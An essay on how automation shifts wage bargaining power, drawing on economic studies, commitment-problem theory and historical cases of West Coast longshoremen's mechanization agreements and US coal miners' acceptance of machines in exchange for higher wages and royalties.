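*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses Dutch data for 2009 to 2020 that link employees to their employers. Workers whose tasks robots could do, such as those in routine blue-collar jobs, earned less and were less likely to be employed after robots arrived, while other workers gained. About half of each effect came from differences in the kind of people that robot-adopting firms hired. Firms that competed with the adopters employed fewer people but paid higher wages. If fear of robots were the main influence on pay, wages at those firms should have fallen. Average pay could have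 risen because the worst-paid workers left first, but the result is still a reason to doubt that robots at competing firms always lower wages.

People who have not yet chosen an occupation can avoid one that a machine threatens. Byambasuren describes a study by Cavounidis and colleagues of US teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to replace them. Young people avoided the occupation, and those who entered it got higher pay to make up for the risk that it would disappear. A threat can therefore raise pay for newcomers, who can go elsewhere, while it weakens the bargaining position of workers who have already spent years learning the job.

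### Why high pay attracts machines

In the bargaining model, a threatened worker can keep the job by accepting less. In practice, wages are often less flexible, because a contract, a minimum wage or a company pay scale fixes them. If the wage in the baseline example were stuck at 70 and a machine would earn the employer 45, the employer would buy the machine, even though both the employer and the worker would be better off at any wage between 40 and 55 than with the machine.

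Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, studied what happens when pay stays fixed in this way. Suppose two jobs are equally easy to automate with a machine that costs 60 a week. One pays 70, which includes a rent of 20 because the worker could produce and earn only 50 elsewhere. The other pays 50 and includes no rent. The employer automates only the first job, where the worker is paid more than the machine costs. This saves the employer 10, but the displaced worker loses the rent of 20, so together they are 10 worse off.

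Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex, between 1980 and 2016. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over and compared it with changes in pay at different points within the group. In groups that lost an additional 10 percentage points of their tasks, wages fell relative to other groups by about 16 percent among lower-paid members and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the extra loss as lost rent, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, because better-paid members were more likely to have had jobs that paid it.

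They also tested this with direct signs of rent, such as how much pay people lose after a layoff and how rarely workers quit. Depending on the measure, the jobs that machines took over had paid 19 to 45 percent more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35 percent. The loss of rent accounted for about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among groups exposed to automation. It also cancelled out 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains, because people moved to jobs in which their work was worth less.

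This is strong evidence that rents attract automation, but the study measures what happened to displaced workers and offers little evidence about threatened ones. It assumes that automation doesn't change the premium in each job. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge an exception when employers and workers bargain efficiently over both pay and jobs, since a worker could then keep a job by accepting lower pay. If workers did make such concessions, employers would have gained some of the rent without anyone losing a job. The main estimates also assume that machines took over only routine tasks, which was more accurate for industrial robots and office software than it is for AI.

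Minimum wages provide another test, because workers cannot legally accept less. Germany introduced one in 2015, and Fortune (2026) reported that plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

Employers can have a similar incentive even when nobody earns a rent. In a town with few employers, a firm that wants one more worker may have to raise everyone's pay. Suppose it can keep nine workers at 69 a week each but must pay all ten 70 to keep a tenth. The tenth worker adds 79 to the weekly wage bill (their own 70 plus an extra 1 for each of the other nine), so the firm would replace that worker with a machine costing 75 a week. The remaining nine then earn 69, though nobody threatened to replace them. *Monopsony and Automation* (Azar, Chugunova and colleagues, 2023) models this and finds that, in theory, employers' power could either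 increase or reduce the harm that further automation does to workers. In US data, employment and wages fell considerably more after robots were introduced in places where a few employers dominated hiring.

### What unions protect, and for whom

If high pay attracts machines, a union that keeps pay high may speed up the loss of its members' jobs. Parolin (2021), in *Automation, occupational earnings trends, and the moderating role of organized labor*, studied 3.3 million employed US adults between 1983 and 2017. Where unions covered more of a state's workers in an industry, pay in routine occupations kept up better with pay in other occupations, but routine occupations' share of employment fell faster. Parolin estimates that if coverage had stayed at its 1983 level, the relative pay of routine work might not have declined, but the average amount of routine work in US occupations might have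 fallen by 21 percent more than it did.

An earlier OECD working paper, *Automation and occupational wage trends*, adds that when union coverage falls in a country, it falls fastest in the most routine occupations. So the workers threatened by automation are losing union protection just as machines become a better alternative for their employers.

These estimates compare places and periods with different union coverage, and a struggling factory can reduce both coverage and pay. The better average pay may also partly reflect the loss of the worst-paid routine jobs. But the direction of the estimates fits the other evidence, as does the pattern of better pay for the remaining workers and losses for those displaced.

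The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames the weakening of US workers on the decline of unions, the falling value of the federal minimum wage and economic policies that tolerated higher unemployment, rather than on technology. Parolin estimates that declining unions account for most of the relative fall in routine workers' pay, which supports part of this argument. But the union and technology explanations are compatible, because in the bargaining model the machine determines how much surplus is left and the union affects how much of it workers get. A strong union can still win workers a good share of the surplus after it falls from 60 to 30, but there is less to share.

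### Pay and exposure to AI

Recent research on AI has compared pay across occupations. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns 2025) uses Anthropic's distinction between automation, in which people hand a task over to the AI, and augmentation, in which they work on it with the AI. For example, asking an AI to write a report is automation, and asking it to check one is augmentation. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports the main result, that a 1 percent increase in exposure to automation goes with 2.3 percent lower hourly wages, while the same increase in exposure to augmentation goes with 2.5 percent higher wages.

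The signs of the estimates are what the bargaining model would predict if automation improves the employer's fallback and augmentation mainly raises joint output. But their sizes are hard to believe as effects of AI, because they would imply that a 10 percent increase in exposure to automation cuts pay by roughly a fifth. A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of exposure tend to occur in the same occupations, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that occupations differed in pay long before anyone used AI in them. The figures also don't show what happened in any negotiation. To find out whether AI has weakened workers' bargaining position, researchers would need to compare settlements for similar workers whose employers differ in how well they could manage without them.

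## What changes when both sides expect the advantage to end?

Most of the examples so far treat a wage bargain as a single event, but workers who are indispensable now often know roughly when they will become replaceable. Suppose a worker and an employer again produce 100 a week together, and the worker has 40 a week without an agreement. This year the wage is 70, which is 30 above the worker's disagreement income. Next year a machine will be able to do the whole job and earn the employer 90 a week after its costs. The employer will then lose nothing if the worker refuses to work, so the worker won't be able to bargain for more than 40.

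| | This year | Next year without the machine | Next year with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's weekly income | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Employer's weekly income | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 130 |

If the employer can install the machine without the worker's help, a strike this year threatens only this year's output. A two-year contract would be worth no more to the worker than two separate one-year contracts. In a dispute lasting both years, the worker would have 80 in total and the employer 90, out of a possible 230. Splitting the remaining 60 equally brings the worker's total to 110, the same as separate contracts paying 70 in the first year and 40 in the second. The two-year contract could only spread that money evenly, at 55 a year.

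The worker can get more if they can keep the machine out, perhaps because the employer needs their help testing it or because a contract term forbids it. Letting the machine in would cost the worker 30 a week next year and bring the employer an extra 60 a week. Any weekly payment between 30 and 60 leaves both better off, and 45 splits the gain equally. The worker has to secure that payment now, because next year they will have nothing to offer in return.

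Once the machine is running, the employer keeps 45 a week if it pays the worker what it promised and 90 if it doesn't. A strike would not make it pay, so the promise is worth only what somebody else can force the employer to pay. If the worker expects a court to award 20 of the 45, accepting the deal would leave the worker 10 a week worse off. The worker therefore refuses, and nobody gets the extra 30 the machine would have produced.

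Employers keep many promises that no court would enforce. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) showed that such an agreement can hold if the employer and the employee have enough to gain from staying together. In this example, they have no such gain once the machine arrives. The employer might still keep its word if it needs other workers, such as the warehouse's loaders, who could strike if it stopped paying the packers it had replaced.

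### Shifting power

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell studied the same difficulty between states. He asked why they go to war when fighting destroys wealth they could have divided. One reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a peaceful deal but cannot bind themselves to keep it. A state that is growing stronger wants to buy off a declining rival. It can hand over what it has today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then take by force. If what it hands over today isn't enough, the declining state fights before it grows weaker.

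In the workplace, the employer is the side growing stronger. Suppose a strike lasting all of this year would win a permanent ban on the machine, giving the worker 40 this year and 70 in every later year. If the employer can't borrow or make a binding promise, the most it can offer instead is all of this year's output, 100, followed by 40 in every later year. The offer is worth 60 more than the strike this year and 30 less in each later year, so a worker with more than two later years in the job does better by striking. With three later years, the strike brings a total of 250 and the offer 220.

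Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. With three later years, the machine's arrival raises what the employer can secure on its own from 90 to 270, a shift of 180, which is more than the 150 saved by avoiding the strike. If machines arrived gradually, each year's shift might be small enough for the employer to pay for out of that year's income. Slowing automation can therefore make a peaceful deal easier to reach.

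Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares the puzzle of war with Hicks's paradox about strikes. A strike costs both sides money, so they should prefer to sign the contract they would eventually agree to without striking first. The comparison is weaker in other respects. States have no court above them, but an employer can sign a contract that a court will enforce, or hand money to a trustee. Powell also notes that access to capital markets eases the problem, and a large company can often borrow against a machine's future earnings. In the example, the employer could use a loan to pay the worker this year for all three years of lost income. The loser of a war also disappears in Powell's basic model, whereas a strike usually ends with the same two sides signing a contract for a few years. Workers can rarely win a permanent ban on the machine, so they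 have less to gain from striking early.

Powell acknowledges that the theory requires a very large shift in power. Its best statistical support comes from US state politics, where parties that expect to lose office adopt procedures that make their policies harder to reverse. Many strikes probably have a simpler cause, such as a union not knowing how much the firm is willing to pay.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies similar reasoning to humanity and AI. In its model, bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if bargaining failed, which can be less than they had before AI. Displaced workers face the same gap. The worker in the example, who used to earn 70, is sure of only 40. But people in the model bargain with the AI itself, whereas workers bargain with an employer that a court can order to pay.

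### Investing less, or automating sooner

Workers may also be unable to commit to a wage in advance. Suppose new equipment would raise joint output from 100 to 160 a week, but only with the worker there to run it. The employer would have to lease the equipment for 40 a week and could not cancel. The equipment is worth having, because it adds 60 and costs 40. But once the employer has signed the lease, it owes the 40 whether or not the worker turns up, so the worker can claim half of the additional 60. The employer would gain 30 and pay 40, so it doesn't sign. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the two sides could fix the wage in advance at 80, each would be 10 a week better off than without the equipment.

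Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, found that shareholders earn less when contracts do not bind, and that a union loses too if its power exceeds a certain level. In this example, workers who can claim half of the surplus earn 70, because the employer doesn't lease the equipment. If they could claim only 30 percent, the employer would keep 42 of the additional 60, enough to cover the lease, and the workers would earn 76.

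Employers have a reason to prefer machines that replace workers, since no workers are left to claim a share of the gains. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) compares investment across countries and industries. Where unions and labour rights were stronger, employers invested less in equipment that needs workers to run it and used more industrial robots. This greater use of robots was especially clear in industries such as car making, where firms cannot easily recover the cost of their equipment. Workers who demand as much as they can while they have a temporary advantage may therefore lose it sooner.

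The data cover whole industries, and Presidente warns that the relationship may not be causal. Japan fits the relationship poorly. Union contracts cover well under 20 percent of workers in Japan and almost all workers in France, yet both countries had roughly 100 robots for every 1,000 employees in the car industry.

### The self-acting mule

British cotton spinning provides a historical test. In the early nineteenth century, skilled men spun cotton on hand mules, which did part of the work under power and left the rest to the spinner. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, and the spinners soon went on strike. Mill owners responded by hiring the engineer Richard Roberts to develop a self-running mule, which he patented in 1825.

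Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. They collected more than 500 reports of strikes from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with patents in each industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents in the same industry, and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The link in textiles became considerably stronger after 1824. It also held after they accounted for wages and output, so high pay alone does not explain it. Textile patents also shifted towards jobs in which workers had not previously organised.

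This is good evidence that strikes encouraged invention, though the draft is preliminary and *The Times* covered only newsworthy disputes. Strikes were not clearly linked to the most important 5 percent of textile patents. The spinners' strike probably did more to hasten the self-acting mule than to inspire it. Aurich and Dittmar quote an observer who wrote in 1836 that inventors had been working on mechanisation for 24 years, but manufacturers pursued it most eagerly during actual or threatened strikes.

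Historians disagree more about what the machine did to the spinners. Aurich and Dittmar report that it created lower-paid jobs and that wages for hand-mule work fell. But Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, studied the records of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm. He found that its spinners controlled how the work was organised and made the firm accept stable piece rates. A price list recorded those rates in 1829, four years after Roberts's patent. The firm spun fine yarn, for which self-acting mules arrived late, so its spinners may have kept their power only because the machine could not yet replace them.

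The strike brought the self-acting mule sooner, but employers who installed it still needed spinners, and skilled men often stayed. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) refers to failed attempts by Lancashire employers to undermine the system in which a skilled "minder" ran the mules with assistants called piecers. Historians also dispute why women did not take over the work. Huberman cites Mary Freifeld's argument that women had stopped passing on the necessary skills, which implies that the new machine still required skill.

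### Which payments survive the loss of power?

Workers who expect to lose their leverage need a form of payment that doesn't depend on the employer's later goodwill. The main options differ in what has to happen after the leverage is gone:

| Form of payment | What still has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Nothing | It is too small for the years of income lost |
| Funded pension | Trustees pay out money they already hold | The fund runs short |
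| Ownership | The firm pays dividends, or somebody buys the shares | Profits fall, or the main owners withhold dividends |
| Royalty on output | The employer pays on each unit it produces | The contract expires, or production moves elsewhere |
| Job guarantee | The employer keeps paying wages | The firm closes, or the guarantee expires |
| Veto | The employer keeps obeying the contract | The contract expires, or a rival uses the machine |

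A lump sum protects workers best against a broken promise, but the employer has to raise all the money at once, and the workers get nothing more if the machine turns out better than expected. A pension is almost as safe if the employer has already paid for it, but no safer than any other promise if the employer has only agreed to contribute later.

Shares give workers part of the machine's earnings whether or not the employer still needs their labor. In the two-year example, a worker who owned a third of the firm would receive 30 of the 90 that the machine earns, replacing the lost 30. But small shareholders depend on company law to protect them from the main owners, and a worker whose job and savings are in the same firm can lose both at once.

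A royalty also grows with production, and US coal miners had one in their 1950 agreement. It is riskier for workers than shares because it usually lasts only as long as a contract, and a union may have to renew it after its members have lost the power to strike. A charge linked to automation also affects how much the employer automates. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), severance for each automated task reduces the firm's saving from automation, so the firm automates less. A lump sum that the employer has already paid does not affect how much it automates.

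A job guarantee is worth little if the firm closes. The 1960 agreement on the US West Coast docks combined job security with money for retirement, so workers depended less on either one. A veto is the least secure of the six. Hollywood's contracts, for example, run for only a few years. But a veto lets workers keep their power instead of selling it. While the veto lasts, they can still sell their consent at a price that reflects what the machine has become worth.

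### Who in the union wants what?

In *Union Attitudes to Labor-saving Innovation*, Dowrick and Spencer (1994) asked when a union would prefer to do without labour-saving technology. Suppose new technology lets each worker do 10 percent more, and wages stay the same. The same amount of work then costs the firm about 10 percent less in labour. If the elasticity of labour demand is 0.5, the firm wants only about 5 percent more work done, so it needs about 5 percent fewer workers. If the elasticity is 2, the firm wants about 20 percent more work, so it hires about 10 percent more workers.

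Unions tend to oppose labour-saving technology when labour demand is inelastic and members care a great deal about jobs. In Dowrick and Spencer's model, a union covering a whole industry is more likely to object than one at a single firm, because a single firm can gain jobs at its rivals' expense. In a simplified version of the model, a union that only wants the largest total rent for its members never objects, however strong it is. Dowrick and Spencer conclude that members' fear of losing their jobs matters more than the union's strength, and that unemployment insurance should soften opposition. Outright opposition may be uncommon. They cite a 1984 survey of 775 British workplaces in which 6 percent of union representatives were strongly resistant to technical change and 27 percent were slightly resistant.

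Dowrick and Spencer also expect less opposition where firms face strong competition, including from abroad. But Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2005), in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, found that freer trade typically increases opposition in a model with two firms in different countries. Inelastic demand and concern for jobs are important in both models.

Members of the same union can weigh jobs and money differently because of their age. Suppose a machine would cost every member 30 a week for the rest of their career, and the employer offers each of them a lump sum equal to five years of that loss. Ignoring interest, a 62-year-old who plans to retire in three years would receive two years' worth more than they lose. A 35-year-old with 30 years to go would receive 25 years' worth less than they lose, and would do much better with a lasting job guarantee, though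 most of its term would be useless to the older colleague.

Age does not always have this effect. A 55-year-old who loses a job may have more trouble than a 30-year-old finding another that pays as well, and so may value a guarantee more. Where employers lay off the newest workers first, older members already have more security, so they are freer to ask for money instead.

If the union votes on the five-year offer and most members have more than five years left to work, they should reject it. The employer could win the vote by offering early pensions to the oldest members and job guarantees to the rest. It could then leave jobs unfilled as people leave. Most of the loss would fall on people who have no vote because they would otherwise have been hired later.

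## What did dockers and coal miners get for accepting machines?

In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast voted two to one for an agreement that let their employers use machines and smaller crews with few restrictions. In return, older members got money when they retired, and all full members got a promise of no layoffs. Much of the burden fell on people who had no vote. The coal miners' union had accepted machines ten years earlier, in exchange for higher wages and a payment into a welfare fund for every ton of coal. By 1961, about two thirds of the jobs in soft coal were gone.

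### Work rules on the docks

Before shipping containers, longshoremen (the American word for dockworkers) moved most cargo piece by piece, in sacks, boxes, bales and barrels. Weir (2012) explains in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* that they worked in pairs because most pieces were too heavy for one person, and because a badly packed load could shift at sea and endanger the ship. A ship earned nothing while it waited for longshoremen. Boyden writes in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* that a short stoppage over a single grievance could easily wipe out an employer's profit.

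The longshoremen had used this leverage since a coastwide strike in 1934. They won a hiring hall in each port, which sent whoever had worked least to the next job, so employers could not reward favourites. They also won rules about how the work was done. A sling could lift no more than 2,100 pounds of many common cargoes, which protected workers from injury and exhaustion. Eight men worked in each hold, often with four resting while the other four worked. When goods arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to restack them on another before loading them, a rule that mostly created work.

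Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU, now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union), decided in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives several reasons. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, union leaders thought new methods would come whatever they did, and they feared the government might otherwise impose a worse settlement. Boyden, a critic of the deal, adds that the union had admitted hardly any new longshoremen since 1948, so many members were close to retirement and liked the idea of a large payment when they left.

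Harry Bridges, the union's president, and his colleagues told members to sell their consent to the machines while they could still get a good price. They reasoned like workers who expect a machine next year and so have to secure payment this year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) for the docks, employers had talked since the early 1950s about sharing the gains from mechanisation. In May 1960 they instead offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for a free hand. The union accepted this new approach, and the two sides spent the next five months arguing over what the employers were buying and how much they would pay.

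### The 1960 agreement

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the result. The association, which represented the employers, promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an earlier trial agreement, the fund came to $29 million. In return, fully registered longshoremen and clerks got the following:

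- pay for at least 35 hours a week if the new methods left them short of work
- $7,920 on retiring at 65 with 25 years' service, which they could instead draw in instalments from the age of 62
- extra benefits for death and disability
- a ban on layoffs caused by higher productivity

The employers limited their risk. The pay guarantee did not cover a slump in trade, and if the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. The fund also discouraged strikes, because employers could withhold up to $13,650, a full day's contribution, for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement. Longshoremen who objected to an order had to keep working while an arbitrator decided, unless they had a genuine safety complaint. The union therefore sold some of its ability to stop a ship on the spot, as well as its rules about slings and pallets.

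The memorandum kept the weight limit for loads that longshoremen built themselves under unchanged conditions, and a gang loading a ship by hand still needed eight men in the hold. But an employer that added a machine or an extra man could count this as a change in method and order heavier loads. Weir describes a greater loss than the memorandum does, writing that the union did not even keep the weight limit.

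These exceptions seem to have mattered more than the rule. Lim (2015), in *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen*, argues that employers raised output by overloading slings, shrinking gangs and making people work faster before they brought in much new machinery. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, cites a union bulletin reporting that accidents rose by 20 percent in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. One year's accident figures prove little, but Keesling cites the economist Paul Hartman, who estimated that productivity was about 32 percent higher in 1964 than in 1960 and that the most important cause was the end of restrictive rules and practices. In the early years, then, employers were paying largely for harder work and smaller crews.

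### The people the fund did not cover

B-men did much of this harder work but had no claim on the fund. They were a new group of regular longshoremen whom the employers and the union took on in 1959. They paid union dues but could not vote, and they chose from the jobs that full members, or A-men, had left, mostly heavy work deep in the hold. Lim counts 743 B-men in San Francisco, about 60 percent of them Black. Many had fathers or other relatives who were full members, and they expected to become full members soon. In 1961 the union told them this would not happen any time soon.

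Employers paid into the fund according to the tonnage that all workers moved, but only workers already fully registered in 1960 could benefit from it. Casual workers, who were hired by the day for jobs the B-men hadn't taken, got nothing, and neither did younger workers who became full members later. The B-men and casuals also made the no-layoff promise cheaper to keep, because in a quiet week employers could give them less work before any A-man ran short.

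In 1963, 82 of the San Francisco B-men lost their registration and with it their jobs. Weir reports that over 80 percent of them were Black, and that the union and employers tried them in secret without telling them the charges. Many fought the decision for eighteen years. Excluding them from the vote probably also made it easier to renew the agreement in 1966.

### How longshoremen and employers divided the gains

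Keesling reproduces the employers' figures for productivity and labour costs. The tonnage includes all general cargo but only a fifth of dry bulk cargo, such as grain, which takes much less labour to move.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, million tons | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Longshore hours, millions | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
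| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Critics of the deal compare the $29 million fund with what employers saved. Keesling cites an estimate that employers had a net gain of $120 million under the first agreement. The table gives a similar figure. If longshoremen had continued to move 0.84 tons an hour, the extra hours needed to move the cargo of 1961 to mid-1966 would have cost about $130 million. On this comparison, the fund was cheap for employers because it returned less than a quarter of the savings to workers.

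But that comparison assumes that hourly pay and benefits would have risen just as fast without the agreement. The labour cost of an hour rose by 43 percent between 1960 and 1966, slightly more than tons handled per hour, and employers paid as much for labour per ton at the end as at the beginning. If the pay rises were part of the deal, longshoremen got most of the early gain in labour productivity, and employers benefited mainly because their ships spent less time in port. Some of the rise would surely have come anyway, so the longshoremen's share of the gain was smaller than this but larger than the first comparison implies.

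The next four years, from 1966 to 1970, were much worse for the longshoremen. Tons per hour rose by 71 percent, but the hourly cost of labour rose by only 18 percent, roughly the rate of inflation, so the labour cost of moving a ton fell by almost a third.

### The guarantee that disappeared

During the first agreement, nobody needed the 35-hour pay guarantee because average hours never fell below 35, partly because the ports were busy with cargo for the Vietnam War. By mid-1966 the union had $13 million of unspent guarantee money, and 8,726 longshoremen received $1,223 each from it.

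According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union then gave up the guarantee in a new agreement that increased retirement payments. Employers would contribute $6.9 million a year for five years, and a longshoreman with 25 years' service could retire at 62 with $13,000. Those who stayed on after qualifying lost $83.33 of that sum for every month they waited, up to $3,000, which encouraged older members to leave quickly. Basic pay went up by 90 cents an hour over the five years.

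The agreement suited members who were about to retire, and Weir puts the average age of full members in San Francisco at over 55. It was far less useful to a man of 40, because container ships were about to arrive in large numbers. Between 1960 and 1977, the longshoremen's hours peaked in 1966. By 1970 they had fallen 26 percent, and nobody had a guaranteed week.

About 42 percent of the votes went against the renewal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that northern California accepted it overwhelmingly, while Seattle, Tacoma, Portland and Wilmington (part of the port of Los Angeles) rejected it. Weir notes that San Francisco let retired members vote, who had little reason to worry about the supply of work. Weir also thinks the B-men would have defeated the agreement if they had been able to vote.

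The renewal also let employers hire skilled machine operators permanently instead of taking whoever was next in line at the hall, another drawback that few people noticed at first. Union officials said this would affect a handful of people in each port, but employers used it widely once container cranes arrived. Boyden describes these "steady men" working long hours for high pay, while most of the others were down to about three days a week. The crane operators did a bottleneck task, and the hiring hall no longer spread the gains among the other dockers.

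### The strike of 1971

On 1 July 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike since 1948. They wanted a full week's pay whether or not there was work, an end to further cuts in gang sizes, and control over packing and unpacking containers. Employers were moving this container work to inland warehouses, where it was done by members of another union, the Teamsters. In San Francisco, many strikers cared most about getting rid of the steady men.

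The strike lasted 134 days in two parts. In October 1971, President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows the government to suspend a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. The union extended the truce and walked out again on 17 January 1972. Boyden argues that extending the truce was a serious mistake, because 230 ships had been vulnerable to a strike just before Christmas and only 47 were when the strike resumed.

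Boyden's account also explains why the employers could hold out so long. The strikers kept loading military cargo, which let the largest shipping lines run most of their ships at a profit. Canadian members of the same union, who had a separate contract, handled American goods that crossed the border by truck and rail. In bargaining theory terms, employers had a high disagreement income. The union had no strike fund, so its members lived on the military work. Keesling cites an employers' estimate that workers lost $45 million in wages and benefits during the first 100 days, or about $3,000 each.

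The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) records what they won, and how much of it the government then took away:

| Term in the February 1972 agreement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| 72 cents an hour more | The federal Pay Board cut it to 42 cents; employers restored the other 30 in 1974 |
| 36 hours' guaranteed pay a week for A-men, 18 for B-men | It survived, with a limit on what employers had to pay |
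| A tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports | A federal judge struck it down in May 1972 |
| Steady men left to further talks | An arbitrator let employers keep them, for up to 22 days a month each |
| A pension of $350 a month at 62, plus $150 until 65 | It survived |

The pay guarantee was less generous than it sounds because employers had to contribute no more than $5.2 million a year. At the agreed basic rate of $5 an hour, this would have paid the full 36 hours a week to about 550 people with no work all year, out of 15,000. The guarantee protected longshoremen against a moderate shortage of work but not against a collapse. In 1973 the union also won a promise that the registered workforce would shrink only as people left, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

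Boyden, writing soon after the strike, called it a failure, but the figures for later years make it look better. Between 1971 and 1977, tons per hour more than doubled again, and so did the hourly cost of labour, while consumer prices rose by about half. After four years in which employers had kept nearly all the gains, longshoremen again got a large share. The strike doesn't fully explain this, because unions in many industries won big pay rises in the 1970s. But it did bring back the guarantee that longshoremen had given up in 1966, even though employers were rapidly learning to do without them.

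### Fewer miners at higher wages

The coal industry had been using machines for decades when its union made its bargain. Cutting machines already produced half of US soft coal in 1913, and mechanical loaders later replaced shovels. The continuous mining machine, which cuts and loads coal in one operation, arrived in 1948. Meanwhile, customers were switching to oil. According to David, in the *West Virginia Encyclopedia*, United Mine Workers president John L. Lewis decided in the late 1940s to encourage mechanisation, accepting that the industry would employ fewer miners at higher pay.

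In March 1950, after a strike by about 370,000 miners, the union and the mine owners signed an agreement that became the basis for the next two decades. It raised pay by 70 cents a day and increased the royalty that owners paid into the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal, the New Zealand Press Association reported. According to David, both sides understood that the union would not resist machines and would get a share of the proceeds. In 1952, seven hours before another strike deadline, Lewis won a further $1.90 a day and another 10 cents a ton, Time reported.

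Miners who kept their jobs did well in the 1950s. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor’s Social Contract* puts the daily wage at $14.75 in 1950 and $24.25 in 1958. Prices rose by only about a fifth in those years. Miners got no general pay rises between 1959 and 1964, but later rises would have brought the same wage to $34.25 by 1970.

Far fewer people earned it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973) for soft coal gives 120,000 production workers in 1970, 7 percent fewer than in 1961. This implies about 129,000 in 1961, compared with the 370,000 who were on strike in 1950, so most of the loss came between 1950 and 1961. Output fell by much less, about 20 percent during the 1950s, and by 1970 it was nearly back to its 1947 record. By then, 44 percent of the coal came from surface mines, where each worker produced more than twice as much as underground.

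### A fund that depended on tonnage

The royalty tied miners' pensions to the sale of coal. When production fell in the late 1950s, so did the fund's income. Its trustees tightened the rules for pensions and medical care in 1960, and in February 1961 they cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75. Retired miners, who could no longer strike, had to wait until October 1965 for the pension to return to $100.

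The union also left the royalty at 40 cents from 1952 to 1971, while consumer prices rose by about half. It won repeated wage increases in the same period. Working miners, who could stop production, gained more from bargaining than the pensioners and displaced miners who relied on the fund.

The pension rules were especially hard on people who had lost their jobs to machines. A miner who had left the industry before February 1965 needed 20 years of work within the 30 years before applying. For example, a miner who started at 20 in 1925, lost his job in 1953 and applied at 60 in 1965 would have worked in the mines for 28 years, but only 18 of them fell within the last 30. He would get no pension unless he could find another year's work in a mine. Those who stayed until 1965 could count all their years. In 1973, after a lawsuit begun in 1969, the fund agreed to easier rules that the Bureau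 of Labor Statistics expected to affect about 17,000 miners and widows.

Even a fair pension rule would have done little for miners in their thirties or forties, because the benefits the Bureau describes were for old age, illness, disability and death. No coal miner had anything like the longshoremen's ban on layoffs, and the union did not make job security one of its main demands until 1966. By then some surface-mining companies in the Midwest were willing to give laid-off miners first claim on vacancies at their other mines in the district. Owners of underground mines refused, saying they could not afford such terms and still compete for power stations' business, and the Midwestern companies withdrew their offer. The union won a form of this right in 1968, long after most of the jobs had gone.

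For mining communities, total wages mattered more than the daily rate. At $14.75 a day, 370,000 miners earned about $5.5 million a day, while 129,000 at $24.25 earned about $3.1 million. If miners worked the same number of days in both years, pay per miner rose 64 percent and total pay fell 43 percent, before adjusting for inflation. Much of that loss fell on Appalachia, which produced 70 percent of the country's soft coal. The royalty returned some money through pensions and medical care, but towns whose miners had moved away or failed to qualify got little of it.

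High union wages and the royalty also gave buyers a reason to look for coal from mines that paid neither. The union tried to prevent this through its contracts. In 1958 most owners agreed to deal only in coal produced on terms as good as the union's. From 1964 they had to pay 80 cents into the fund, twice the normal royalty, for each ton they bought from a producer that had not paid the royalty. Independent mine owners challenged this clause, and the National Labor Relations Board ruled against it, but the union later got the ruling overturned. These clauses suggest that cheaper non-union coal was a growing worry, though the Bureau reported in 1973 that the vast majority of soft-coal miners still worked in union mines.

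### What if the unions had refused?

Weir describes how longshoremen in Los Angeles organised against the first agreement, and how employers defeated them by sending ships to other Californian ports and carrying the cargo overland. The opposition could not succeed in one port while longshoremen on the rest of the coast kept loading ships.

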